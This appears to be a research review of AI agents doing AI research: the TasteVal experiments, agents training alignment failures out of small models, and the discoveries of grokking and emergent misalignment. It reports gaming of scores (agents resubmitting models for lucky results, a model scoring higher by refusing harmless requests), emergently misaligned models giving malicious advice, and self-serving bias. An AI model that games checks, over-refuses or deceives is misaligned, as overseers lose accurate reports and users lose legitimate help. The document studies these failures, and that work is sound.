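None of the 540 was invented. Fable 5.0 also labeled about 1,600 experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, including failed ones, and found no inventions there either. Most submissions were composed in runs with a multiplier of 0.5x or more, and most were tuned in runs below that.

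The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their final submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. With 40 GPU-hours and a score after every attempt, combining known methods may be the best strategy. Because success on TasteVal may not require invention, it doesn't show that models can invent, and the lack of invention in their submissions is only weak evidence that they can't.

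Humans and Fable 5.1 differed more clearly in how they handled noise. Training a network involves random choices, such as the initial values of the parameters, so the same recipe gives a slightly different score each time. If three identical runs give losses of 3.10, 3.12 and 3.14, a new idea that gives 3.11 hasn't shown any improvement. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people with the strongest results measured this spread in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

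Fable 5.1 tended to pack several training runs into one experiment, while the human experts usually changed one thing at a time. Fable 5.1 also seldom canceled an experiment partway unless the code had a bug. The best human runs averaged about 5.4 canceled experiments, compared with 0.6 for Fable 5.1.

These habits didn't stop Fable 5.1 from matching the experts, perhaps because the tasks reward a good final model however the Researcher arrived at it. They would matter more in a study whose finding is a small difference between two networks, because someone who doesn't know the spread can't tell whether such a difference is real.

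Skilled designers also save compute by not running experiments whose results they can predict. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from four tasks, given each experiment's description and the earlier results from the same run. They divided each error by the typical change in score between consecutive experiments in that run. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608, and random variation in training and scoring sets a floor of at least about 0.211. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the two. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of it by October 2030, with an interval of October 2029 to December 2031.

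Extra thinking between experiments may help too. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a version of Opus 5.0 that couldn't sit idle until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This version often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and conditions for stopping an experiment early. It used compute about 1.38 times as efficiently as the standard version, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement, and each run cost 53% more.

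### Hiding the score

The tasks in TasteVal are easy to check by design. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise, and the validation data come from the same source as the test data. Researchers often have no such score and have to build their own measure of progress.

To see how much the models relied on the score, Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks. The Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and had no validation data. The multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14x to 0.057x for the older Opus 4.5, though neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks. The experts had worked with the score visible and would probably have done worse without it, so these figures likely understate how well the models compare with people under the same conditions.

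Without a score to check against, both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Performance dropped by about the same amount for both models, so there is no sign yet that newer models are getting better at working without a score.

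Even in these versions, Jaffe and Sherburn had picked the problem. If models are improving more slowly at choosing problems, TasteVal overstates how fast their research taste is improving overall.

### Agents that train models to behave better

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the same kind of scored search to a less clear-cut goal. An alignment failure is behavior that a model's developers don't want, such as lying under pressure. The team, most of it at Anthropic, chose ten widely studied failures that a deployed model could plausibly show. It then had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train each failure out of a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Anthropic had previously given Claude another scored problem, finding ways for weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones.

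The right-hand column of the table shows how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the best method closed.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately "knows" to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
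| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial wrapper | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
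| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The search for each failure began with four agents that surveyed the literature. Five more agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote a short paper describing its top choice before seeing any results for it. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model and shared the result with all five agents. The ten searches produced 1,601 methods.

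For each failure, people had selected three to five benchmarks and checked samples of each by hand. The share of the gap that a method closes on benchmark b is

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

If the untrained model scores 0.4 and the trained one scores 0.7, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents were trying to raise the geometric mean of this share across benchmarks. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 29%, and a method that makes no progress on one of them scores zero however well it does on the others.

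Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but this check was loose. It compared confidence intervals on samples of 200 to 300 questions, so it caught only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points on five failures, but none of these drops was large enough to disqualify a method.

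A second monitor, which read the logs afterwards, confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. TasteVal's best experts, by contrast, repeated runs to avoid mistaking noise for a real effect. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

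### Testing the methods on new benchmarks and models

Agents that work on a few benchmarks for two days might find a trick that works only on those benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark from them for each failure. For example, the agents working on prompt injection used tests in which hostile text tries to override a model's instructions, and the hidden benchmark tested the model as an agent using software tools. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

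They then used the secret benchmark to choose among the leading methods and tested the chosen one in two more ways. First, they applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. Second, they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to draw out bad behavior over several turns of conversation and a judge model scores the result. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every kind of failure and conversation length. The Petri test is the strongest because nobody had used Petri to select the methods.

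These results depended on the choice of benchmarks. When one team of agents worked on a single prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, giving each team one benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, and the average change on the benchmarks it hadn't seen was close to zero.

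Even with several benchmarks, the last part of the optimization may have achieved little. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did as well on the Petri audit as the winning method. On prompt injection, a method from the middle had already achieved 6.2 of the 6.6 points of improvement. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they checked only four methods on each of these two failures.

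In a later experiment, 12 agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten safety dimensions at once, using Petri as the score. The highest-scoring version reached 48, partly by refusing harmless requests, while the best version that Chen and colleagues accepted reached 22. They had expected such refusals and set a limit on them in advance, since refusing more often is the easiest way for a model to look safer.

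### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each chose the failure they felt most confident about and spent up to eight hours per idea proposing a training method. AI assistants could help with literature searches and writing, but the idea had to be the researcher's own. This produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team then implemented each idea, trained the model with three random seeds and scored the results the same way as the agents' methods.

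On all seven failures, the best agent method beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues report that the best human idea closed 10% of the gap on jailbreaks and 12% on sycophancy, while the agents closed 67% and 26%. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9 hours). That average includes failures on which every human idea scored zero, where the agents needed only a valid method that scored above zero. On the four failures where a human idea passed the ability check and scored above zero, the average was 8.6 hours.

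Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison. The agents saw a score after every attempt and could adjust, while the researchers submitted a plan and never saw a result. The geometric mean adds to the researchers' disadvantage, because an idea that fails on one benchmark scores zero overall, and a person who saw that result might have fixed the problem within an hour. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. The recruits may not represent the strongest researchers, who might have had more time and better resources.

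On deception, Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the six human researchers closed 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best method from each run, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. The best agent method did 20% better than the best human method. Both had the same central idea of training the model to give the honest answer under pressure that it already gives without pressure. They differed mainly in the details, which are easier to get right after many attempts.

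TasteVal is fairer in this respect because its experts could run experiments and respond to the results. The best model's final scores were 14% above the best expert's. The two studies used very different tasks, but together they suggest that much of the agents' large lead in the Anthropic study came from being able to run experiments.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas would help the agents. In 30 runs the agents started from a researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own starting point. Agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully before they could change or abandon it. Both groups reached similar scores. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made their early methods more varied, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

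Starting from a human's idea adds little when an agent can make 150 scored attempts. In both groups, people had still chosen the failures, benchmarks and rules, and all the agents began by reading a survey of published research. The agents' own ideas mostly followed that research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique.

When Chen and colleagues allowed only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising, the agents produced more novel ones. Benchmark scores were as good or better, but in the Petri audit the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

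The last experiment was closer to how a company might use these agents. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best one closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, with the full training, closed 72%. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimizing its score on the audit itself, so the 65% may overstate how well the training would work elsewhere.

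Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Agents have no score to improve on these failures until someone notices them and works out how to measure them.

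## Noticing a surprising result

An anomaly is a result that conflicts with what the researcher had reason to expect. A program can flag a number that falls outside a range, but someone has to set the range and decide whether the number is a bug, a fluke or something new. Experts often suspect a mistake first. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played an unconventional move that helped it win a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalls that Go players thought the operator might have made an error.

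Silver's recollection is one of 26 first-hand accounts in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) of AI systems surprising the people who built or studied them. Sixteen of the accounts were previously undocumented, and Dharna and colleagues remark that such stories mostly circulate informally. The record is also one-sided, because it can't include anomalies that nobody noticed. Two well-known discoveries about neural networks, grokking and emergent misalignment, are useful cases because members of both teams have described how they noticed them.

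### Grokking

Researchers at OpenAI wanted to know how many example sums a small transformer needs before it can do sums that weren't in its training data. They used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 50 + 60 is 13 modulo 97. Each number was a separate abstract symbol, and nothing in the symbols indicated that 50 comes after 49.

Networks trained on small datasets tend to memorize them. Their accuracy on the training examples reaches 100%, while their loss on validation data, the examples held back for testing, starts to rise. Researchers usually stop training at this point.

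Alethea Power, who led the team, told a conference in September 2022 that one day they got lucky, "And by lucky, I mean forgetful." According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the colleague in charge of the run left for a vacation without switching it off, and automatic tests then showed the rest of the team that the network had become accurate on unseen sums. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left several experiments running for days instead of hours and found on their return that the experiments had worked. The accounts differ on who saw the result first, but in both the extra training was an accident.

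Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) called the effect grokking and then produced it on purpose. In the best-known run in *Grokking*, they trained a network on half of the 9,312 possible divisions modulo 97. They trained it for a million steps without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that helps networks generalize, to show how late generalization can come. The network fitted its training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing until step 100,000, and its validation accuracy caught up only near step 1,000,000.

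Whether a script would have revealed this depends on when it stopped and what it recorded.

| What the script does | What it would have shown for this run |
|---|---|
| Stops when training accuracy nears 100% | A network that has memorized its examples, before step 1,000 |
| Stops when validation loss rises | A failed run, since the loss rises from about step 100 to step 100,000 |
| Stops after 100,000 steps, the team's budget for most experiments | Almost no generalization |
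| Runs for a million steps and reports only the final accuracy | An ordinary success |
| Runs for a million steps and records both accuracies throughout | Generalization about 1,000 times later than memorization |

The accident was informative only because the team's software was still testing the network on unseen sums. People recognized from the test results that the delay was strange. They had some basis for comparison. Researchers had already seen small late gains in accuracy, and had occasionally seen validation loss fall, rise and fall again, but they had not seen a delay this long followed by near-perfect accuracy.

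If the team had forgotten a different run, it could have learned nothing. Power and colleagues found long delays mainly when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose together. On one task, when the network trained on about 25 to 30% of the examples, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. Five such cuts would make the wait five to eight times as long.

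A script could train every network 1,000 times longer, but that would take about 1,000 times as much compute, most of it probably wasted. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reports delayed generalization on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed a slightly unusual setup. Even the long runs in *Grokking* left some cases unresolved. On one of the more complicated formulas, the network never generalized within its budget, even with 95% of the examples, and we can't tell from such a run whether it would have done so later.

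### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment through an extra question in another project. They were studying whether language models can describe behavior they learned in training. They took some already trained models and trained them further (fine-tuned them) on a narrow dataset of answers to coding requests. The code in these answers had security holes that the answers didn't mention. The team then found that the models could report that they wrote unsafe code.

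The team also asked the models whether they were aligned with human values. In a comment reproduced in the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*, Betley says the models fine-tuned on insecure code gave themselves much lower scores. Other models in the project had described their learned behavior fairly well, so, as Betley recalls, the team took the answer seriously and thought that maybe they should test whether the models really were misaligned.

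The models were misaligned. They gave malicious advice, deceived people and sometimes praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. The team published these results in 2025 as a separate paper.

A script that logged only the project's target would have recorded how often a model wrote insecure code and whether it admitted this, and both results would have looked fine. The alignment question was easy to add, but nobody needed the answer for the original project. Even after the low scores came back, the team could have dismissed them as meaningless, because a language model's statements about itself are often unreliable.

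After the announcement, some people said they would have expected the result. The team had anticipated this reaction. Before publication, they showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans reports that these researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a podcast interview from mid-2026, he also says he knows of no theory that predicted the effect.

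As with grokking, the effect would have been easy to miss under slightly different conditions. The team worked mostly with GPT-4o, one of the stronger models available at the time. Weaker models trained on the same insecure code showed much less misalignment, so a team with a smaller budget might have seen nothing worth pursuing. Evans thinks the weaker models may not have understood why the code was bad.

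The team then trained GPT-4o on altered versions of the dataset. The misalignment disappeared when they removed the security holes, and most of it disappeared when they kept the holes but had the user ask for insecure code for a security class. Without these comparisons, the team could not have known whether the insecure code, the apparent deception of the user or fine-tuning itself caused the misalignment.

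Even researchers who know about the effect can miss it. Evans describes "helpful-only" models that Anthropic had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it could measure dangerous capabilities. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had not realized while using them internally.

### A formula for surprise

Statisticians have a way to measure how surprising a result is. Bayesian surprise is the distance between what someone believed before seeing the data (the prior) and what they should believe afterwards (the posterior):

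$$\text{surprise}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\theta\mid D)\,\|\,P(\theta)\big)=\int_0^1 P(\theta\mid D)\,\ln\frac{P(\theta\mid D)}{P(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

Here θ is the unknown quantity and D is the data. The integral is the average log-ratio of the new belief to the old one, measured in nats. If the data leave the belief unchanged, the surprise is zero.

For grokking, let θ be the probability that a run generalizes long after it has memorized its examples. A researcher who thinks this is unlikely might have the prior Beta(1, 9), a distribution over θ with an average of 1/(1+9), or 10%. To update the prior, the researcher adds 1 to the first number for each run that generalizes late and 1 to the second for each run that doesn't.

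Suppose the researcher trains five networks and all five generalize late. The posterior is Beta(6, 9), with an average of 40%, and the surprise is

$$\ln 2002-5\left(\tfrac16+\tfrac17+\dots+\tfrac1{14}\right)\approx 7.60-4.84=2.76\ \text{nats}$$

The Beta(1, 9) prior gave a probability of 1 in 2002 to all five networks generalizing late. If none of them does, the posterior is Beta(1, 14), and the surprise is ln(14/9) − 5/14, or about 0.08 nats. The researcher learns little from that outcome because the prior gave it a probability of 64%.

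The surprise also depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who doesn't know how neural networks behave might treat every value of θ as equally likely, which is the prior Beta(1, 1). Five late generalizations out of five would then give only 0.96 nats of surprise. The result stands out more to someone who knows how networks normally behave.

A script could calculate any of these numbers and use them to rank results, but someone first has to define θ. Before grokking was discovered, nobody had a reason to define the probability of late generalization or collect data on it. Likewise, nobody measuring how much insecure code a model wrote would have calculated how surprising its opinions on Hitler were.

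### Agents that search for surprises

One way around this is to have a language model investigate a very large number of questions. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) gave agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o a dataset but no research question. The agents proposed hypotheses, wrote code to test them and looked for results that would change the model's estimate of whether a hypothesis was true. It used 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioral science, and each search could test up to 500 hypotheses.

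Agarwal and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's prior belief in a hypothesis by asking it several times whether the hypothesis was true and counting the yes answers. After the experiment, they showed it the results and asked again. They then calculated the Bayesian surprise, but counted a result as surprising only if the average belief had crossed 50%. The search favored lines of inquiry that had already produced surprising results, but some of it went to less explored lines.

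This rule is stricter than the formula. In the grokking example, five late generalizations out of five move the average belief from 10% to 40%, so the result would not count as a surprise, even though it scores 2.76 nats under the formula. With the same prior, it would take eight out of eight to reach 50%. AutoDiscovery makes reversals even harder by pooling the answers from before and after the experiment in the posterior. If GPT-4o said yes 2 times out of 10 beforehand and 7 times out of 10 afterwards, the pooled average would be about 45%, and the search would record no surprise.

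Counting reversals makes sense for an agent that is looking for mistaken beliefs. It works less well for early evidence of a rare effect, which may be worth following up long before anyone thinks the effect is more likely than not to be real.

AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more surprising results than other search methods with the same budget. Agarwal and colleagues measured surprise with GPT-4o, so they also asked people. Three annotators with graduate training in science or engineering rated each of 1,620 hypotheses, pooled from searches that used four different reward signals. The table shows average ratings from 0 to 1.

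| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Asking GPT-4o directly whether a result was surprising worked badly, but comparing its beliefs before and after the experiment worked much better. One likely reason is that the comparison has the model state an expectation before it sees the result, as Betley and Evans's survey did with people.

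The other two columns are less encouraging, because people found the surprising hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the rest. Many of the surprises may have been dull because more of them came from the model abandoning a belief than from adopting one. A typical surprise was a plausible relationship that didn't show up in the data.

The annotators' agreement scores also ranged from 0.51 to 0.71. The agents analyzed tables of data that people had already collected. An agent studying neural networks would also have to decide which networks to train, for how long, and which outputs to save. In the case of grokking, those decisions determined whether there was a surprising result to notice.

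### Planted false results

Researchers can also test noticing directly by inserting false results into a study and seeing whether an agent objects. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) did this with 30 neuroscience papers. It turned each paper into a map of subtopics, studies and results, in which some subtopics become available only after the agent has explored others. The agent picks a subtopic, proposes a study and reads the results. It then chooses whether to repeat the study, move to a new subtopic or draw a conclusion.

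Cui controls the probability that the agent receives a plausible but false result that contradicts the original paper. Cui counts the agent as noticing if it immediately asks to repeat the study. The system prompt doesn't warn that results may be false, but after each study the agent reads that it may repeat the work if the outcome looks unreliable.

Cui tested five models from 2025, namely OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Cui showed the models the false results in isolation and asked whether each was scientifically valid, many of them were right about half the time, no better than guessing. During the full inquiry, they sometimes chose to repeat an even smaller share of the false results. Cui suggests that keeping a long story coherent and moving it forward left the models less attention for checking the latest result.

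That explanation is plausible, but the comparison with guessing is weaker than it looks. A model has to give a verdict in the isolated test. During the inquiry, repeating a study is optional and takes up a turn, and the models seldom chose it. Cui reports that they repeated true results far less often than false ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. Suppose that one result in five is false, and an agent repeats 30% of the false results and 2% of the true ones. It would miss most of the false results, but 79% of the results it repeated would be false. A low rate of repeated studies could therefore reflect caution about wasting effort as well as a failure to notice false results.

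Cui didn't report how well neuroscientists do on the same false results, and if a result is plausible enough, nobody can reject it without more data. Some of the models' skill may also come from memory, since all of them except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their training data ended. However, that comparison covers overall performance, not the detection of false results.

InquiTree tests only half of noticing, because its odd results are always errors and an agent that distrusts anything unexpected would do well. Such an agent might have rerun the overlong grokking experiment with the usual stopping rule, seen the expected failure and moved on. A better test would mix false results with true but strange ones and check whether the agent can tell them apart. It would also use networks that the agent can train and inspect, because rerunning a deep learning experiment is often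 easy and can expose a fluke. Models released in 2026 might do better on either test. They far outperform the 2025 models on tasks where success can be scored, but that doesn't show how well they notice things they weren't asked to look for.

### Looking for differences between models

Surprising results are easier to notice when an agent can compare two models. If it has versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning, it can use the earlier version as the baseline and treat any consistent difference in behavior as a candidate anomaly, without needing a theory of how the model should behave. It can send both versions thousands of prompts and compare the answers, which few people would have the patience to do.

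The Petri audits that Chen and colleagues ran on trained and untrained models come close to this, but people decided in advance which kinds of bad behavior to look for. A search for any difference between the models would need fewer such decisions, although someone would still have to decide which differences matter.

The alignment question that Betley and Evans's team asked can also be automated. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compares models' descriptions of themselves with separate measurements of how harmful they are. Misaligned models described themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after further training improved their behavior. A developer could therefore ask a model about itself after every stage of training with little effort. But a model trying to hide its intentions could lie, so these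 reports can only supplement tests of its behavior.

Comparing a model's answers to slightly different prompts can reveal a bias even when each answer looks reasonable by itself. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Evans, describes a test in which Claude estimated the probability that the AI investment bubble will burst. Its estimates were lower when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

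Agents that compare models can still miss a difference if they use the wrong prompts. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on recipes in which only the seafood dishes were poisonous. The model behaved normally on general questions, such as suggesting freelancing as a way to make money quickly. But when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. An agent that sent thousands of ordinary prompts would probably have found nothing wrong. An agent that had read the training data might have thought to ask about the sea, but only if it guessed that the seafood recipes would affect answers about topics other than food.

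Inspecting the network directly might help in such cases. Evans's team has trained language models to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary words. He says these descriptions can recover information the model is hiding, but they also include made-up explanations. They might reveal a hidden behavior while it is active, but he is less hopeful that they could find one that nothing has triggered yet.

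### Improving the odds

Researchers and agents can improve their chances of recognizing an anomaly. The easiest way is to write down a prediction before each experiment, as one version of Opus 5.0 often did in TasteVal. A prediction written as a number is hard to reinterpret later, and it makes a mismatch visible even when the result looks reasonable.

Logging more than the target metric also helps, as long as someone looks at the logs. In both discoveries, the important number came from a measurement that the immediate goal didn't require. One was a test on unseen sums after the run should have ended, and the other was a question about human values. But a researcher who records 200 quantities, each with a 1% chance of looking odd by accident, should expect about two false alarms per experiment.

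Repetition separates these accidents from real effects. Power and colleagues ran each experiment with at least three random seeds, and used seven where they measured how long generalization took. For language models, repetition also means asking the same question many times. Evans notes that a fine-tuned model can give a normal answer to a question and then a malicious one when asked again. If a model misbehaves in 5% of its answers, a researcher needs about 60 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and if it misbehaves once in 1,000 answers, about 3,000. Agents can easily collect this many samples, but Fable 5.1 seldom repeated its training runs in TasteVal.

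Reading the raw outputs can reveal behavior that no metric measures. When OpenAI repeated the emergent misalignment experiment with models that write out their reasoning, some wrote that they needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". An average harmfulness score would have shown the problem but not this clue to its cause.

Raw outputs don't always contain a clue that a reader could recognize. In another experiment, Evans's team trained a model to prefer owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and filtered out any numbers associated with owls. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, most strongly when both models descended from the same base model. The researchers discovered the preference by asking the second model about its favorite animal.

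## Judging whether a measure captures what it names

After Betley and Evans's team noticed the strange opinions of models fine-tuned on insecure code, they needed a way to measure misalignment before they could compare models. A measure turns an idea like "misaligned" or "good at reasoning" into a number. If the number doesn't capture the idea, the measure has poor construct validity, even if the number is precise and repeatable. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark has high construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the property the researcher wants to measure.

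### Checking a measure

A good measure covers the whole property, changes when the property changes and stays the same when only other things change. The induction score can miss part of the property, because it does not measure whether a head raises the probability of the right token. To check whether the score tracks the property, a researcher could disable the lower-layer head that an induction head depends on and see whether the score falls.

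A head can also score perfectly on the repeated-token test without matching any tokens. The right place to look is always exactly N−1 tokens back, so a head that always looked that far back, whatever the text, would get a perfect score. Testing on random text with no repeat would reveal the difference, because this head's attention pattern would stay the same while a real induction head's would change.

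Psychologists developed construct validity for properties that nobody can check directly, such as personality. They call a test's coverage of the property its content validity. Because they usually can't change someone's personality to see whether the score changes too, they compare scores across people. Scores on two tests of the same property should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and scores on tests of different properties should correlate less (discriminant validity). Researchers who study neural networks can both compare scores and change the property, since they can retrain or alter a network as often as their budget allows.

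### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models wouldn't predict it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If abilities can appear this suddenly, a larger model might also acquire a dangerous one without warning.

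In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps come mostly from the choice of metric. A model's loss usually falls smoothly as the model gets larger, so the probability p that it gets a single token right rises smoothly too. Suppose that an answer has L tokens and that the model's errors on them are independent. Then

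$$\text{exact match}\approx p^{L},\qquad \text{expected wrong tokens}\approx L(1-p)$$

Exact match gives credit only if every token is right. For answers of ten tokens, three models of increasing size might look like this:

| Probability of a correct token | Exact match on ten tokens | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1 |

A graph of wrong tokens shows the three models improving in equal steps, but a graph of exact match makes it look as if the two smaller models can't do the task and the largest suddenly can. A small test set exaggerates the jump. With 100 questions, the weakest model has a 91% chance of getting none right and appearing to have no ability.

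Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on two arithmetic tasks with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That figure would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those metrics anyway. The team also produced sudden jumps in image networks by deliberately choosing harsh metrics.

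The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the curves it predicts look much like the published ones.

### Whether exact match is the right measure

Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. Wei thinks partial credit for 37 would be unhelpful, even though 37 may be closer than −2.591, and that any rule for assigning partial credit would be arbitrary.

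Berti and colleagues make a similar objection to token edit distance. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, 2724 and 9723 are both one edit away from it, though the first is off by 7,000 and the second by 1. So the smooth metric measures how much the answer looks like the right one, which isn't obviously closer to "ability to add" than exact match is.

A script can compute both curves from the same outputs, but choosing between them takes judgment about what the measure is for. Someone who uses the model as a calculator should look at exact match, while someone who wants early warning of a dangerous ability might prefer the per-token measure, which changes while exact match is still near zero.

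The warning is useful only if the smooth measure predicts when the harsh one will jump. Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could, and considered the question open. The table above makes prediction look easy because it assumes that errors are independent and that we know how p will grow. In Quanta Magazine (2024), Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said that the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues didn't explain which metrics would show a jump or when, so in that sense the abilities were still unpredictable.

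Even deciding whether a curve contains a jump requires a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues computed an emergence score by dividing the total gain by a typical step between neighboring models, and according to Berti and colleagues, they counted only scores above 100 as emergent. Berti and colleagues give an example of four models with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The gain is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, far below the threshold, although most people would probably call the last step a jump.

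### Defining emergence by loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, changed the other axis of the graph from model size to pre-training loss, the loss on the large body of text that a model first learns from. They call an ability emergent if models with a lower pre-training loss have it and models with a higher one lack it.

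The team trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. Models of different sizes that had reached the same loss performed about equally well. On eight tasks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and math word problems in each language, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, when performance began to improve.

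This definition also accounts for the older observations about size. If loss falls with the number of parameters N as

$$L(N)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling can remove and N₀ and α are constants, then a threshold in loss corresponds to a single threshold in model size. Models just below that size would appear to lack the ability.

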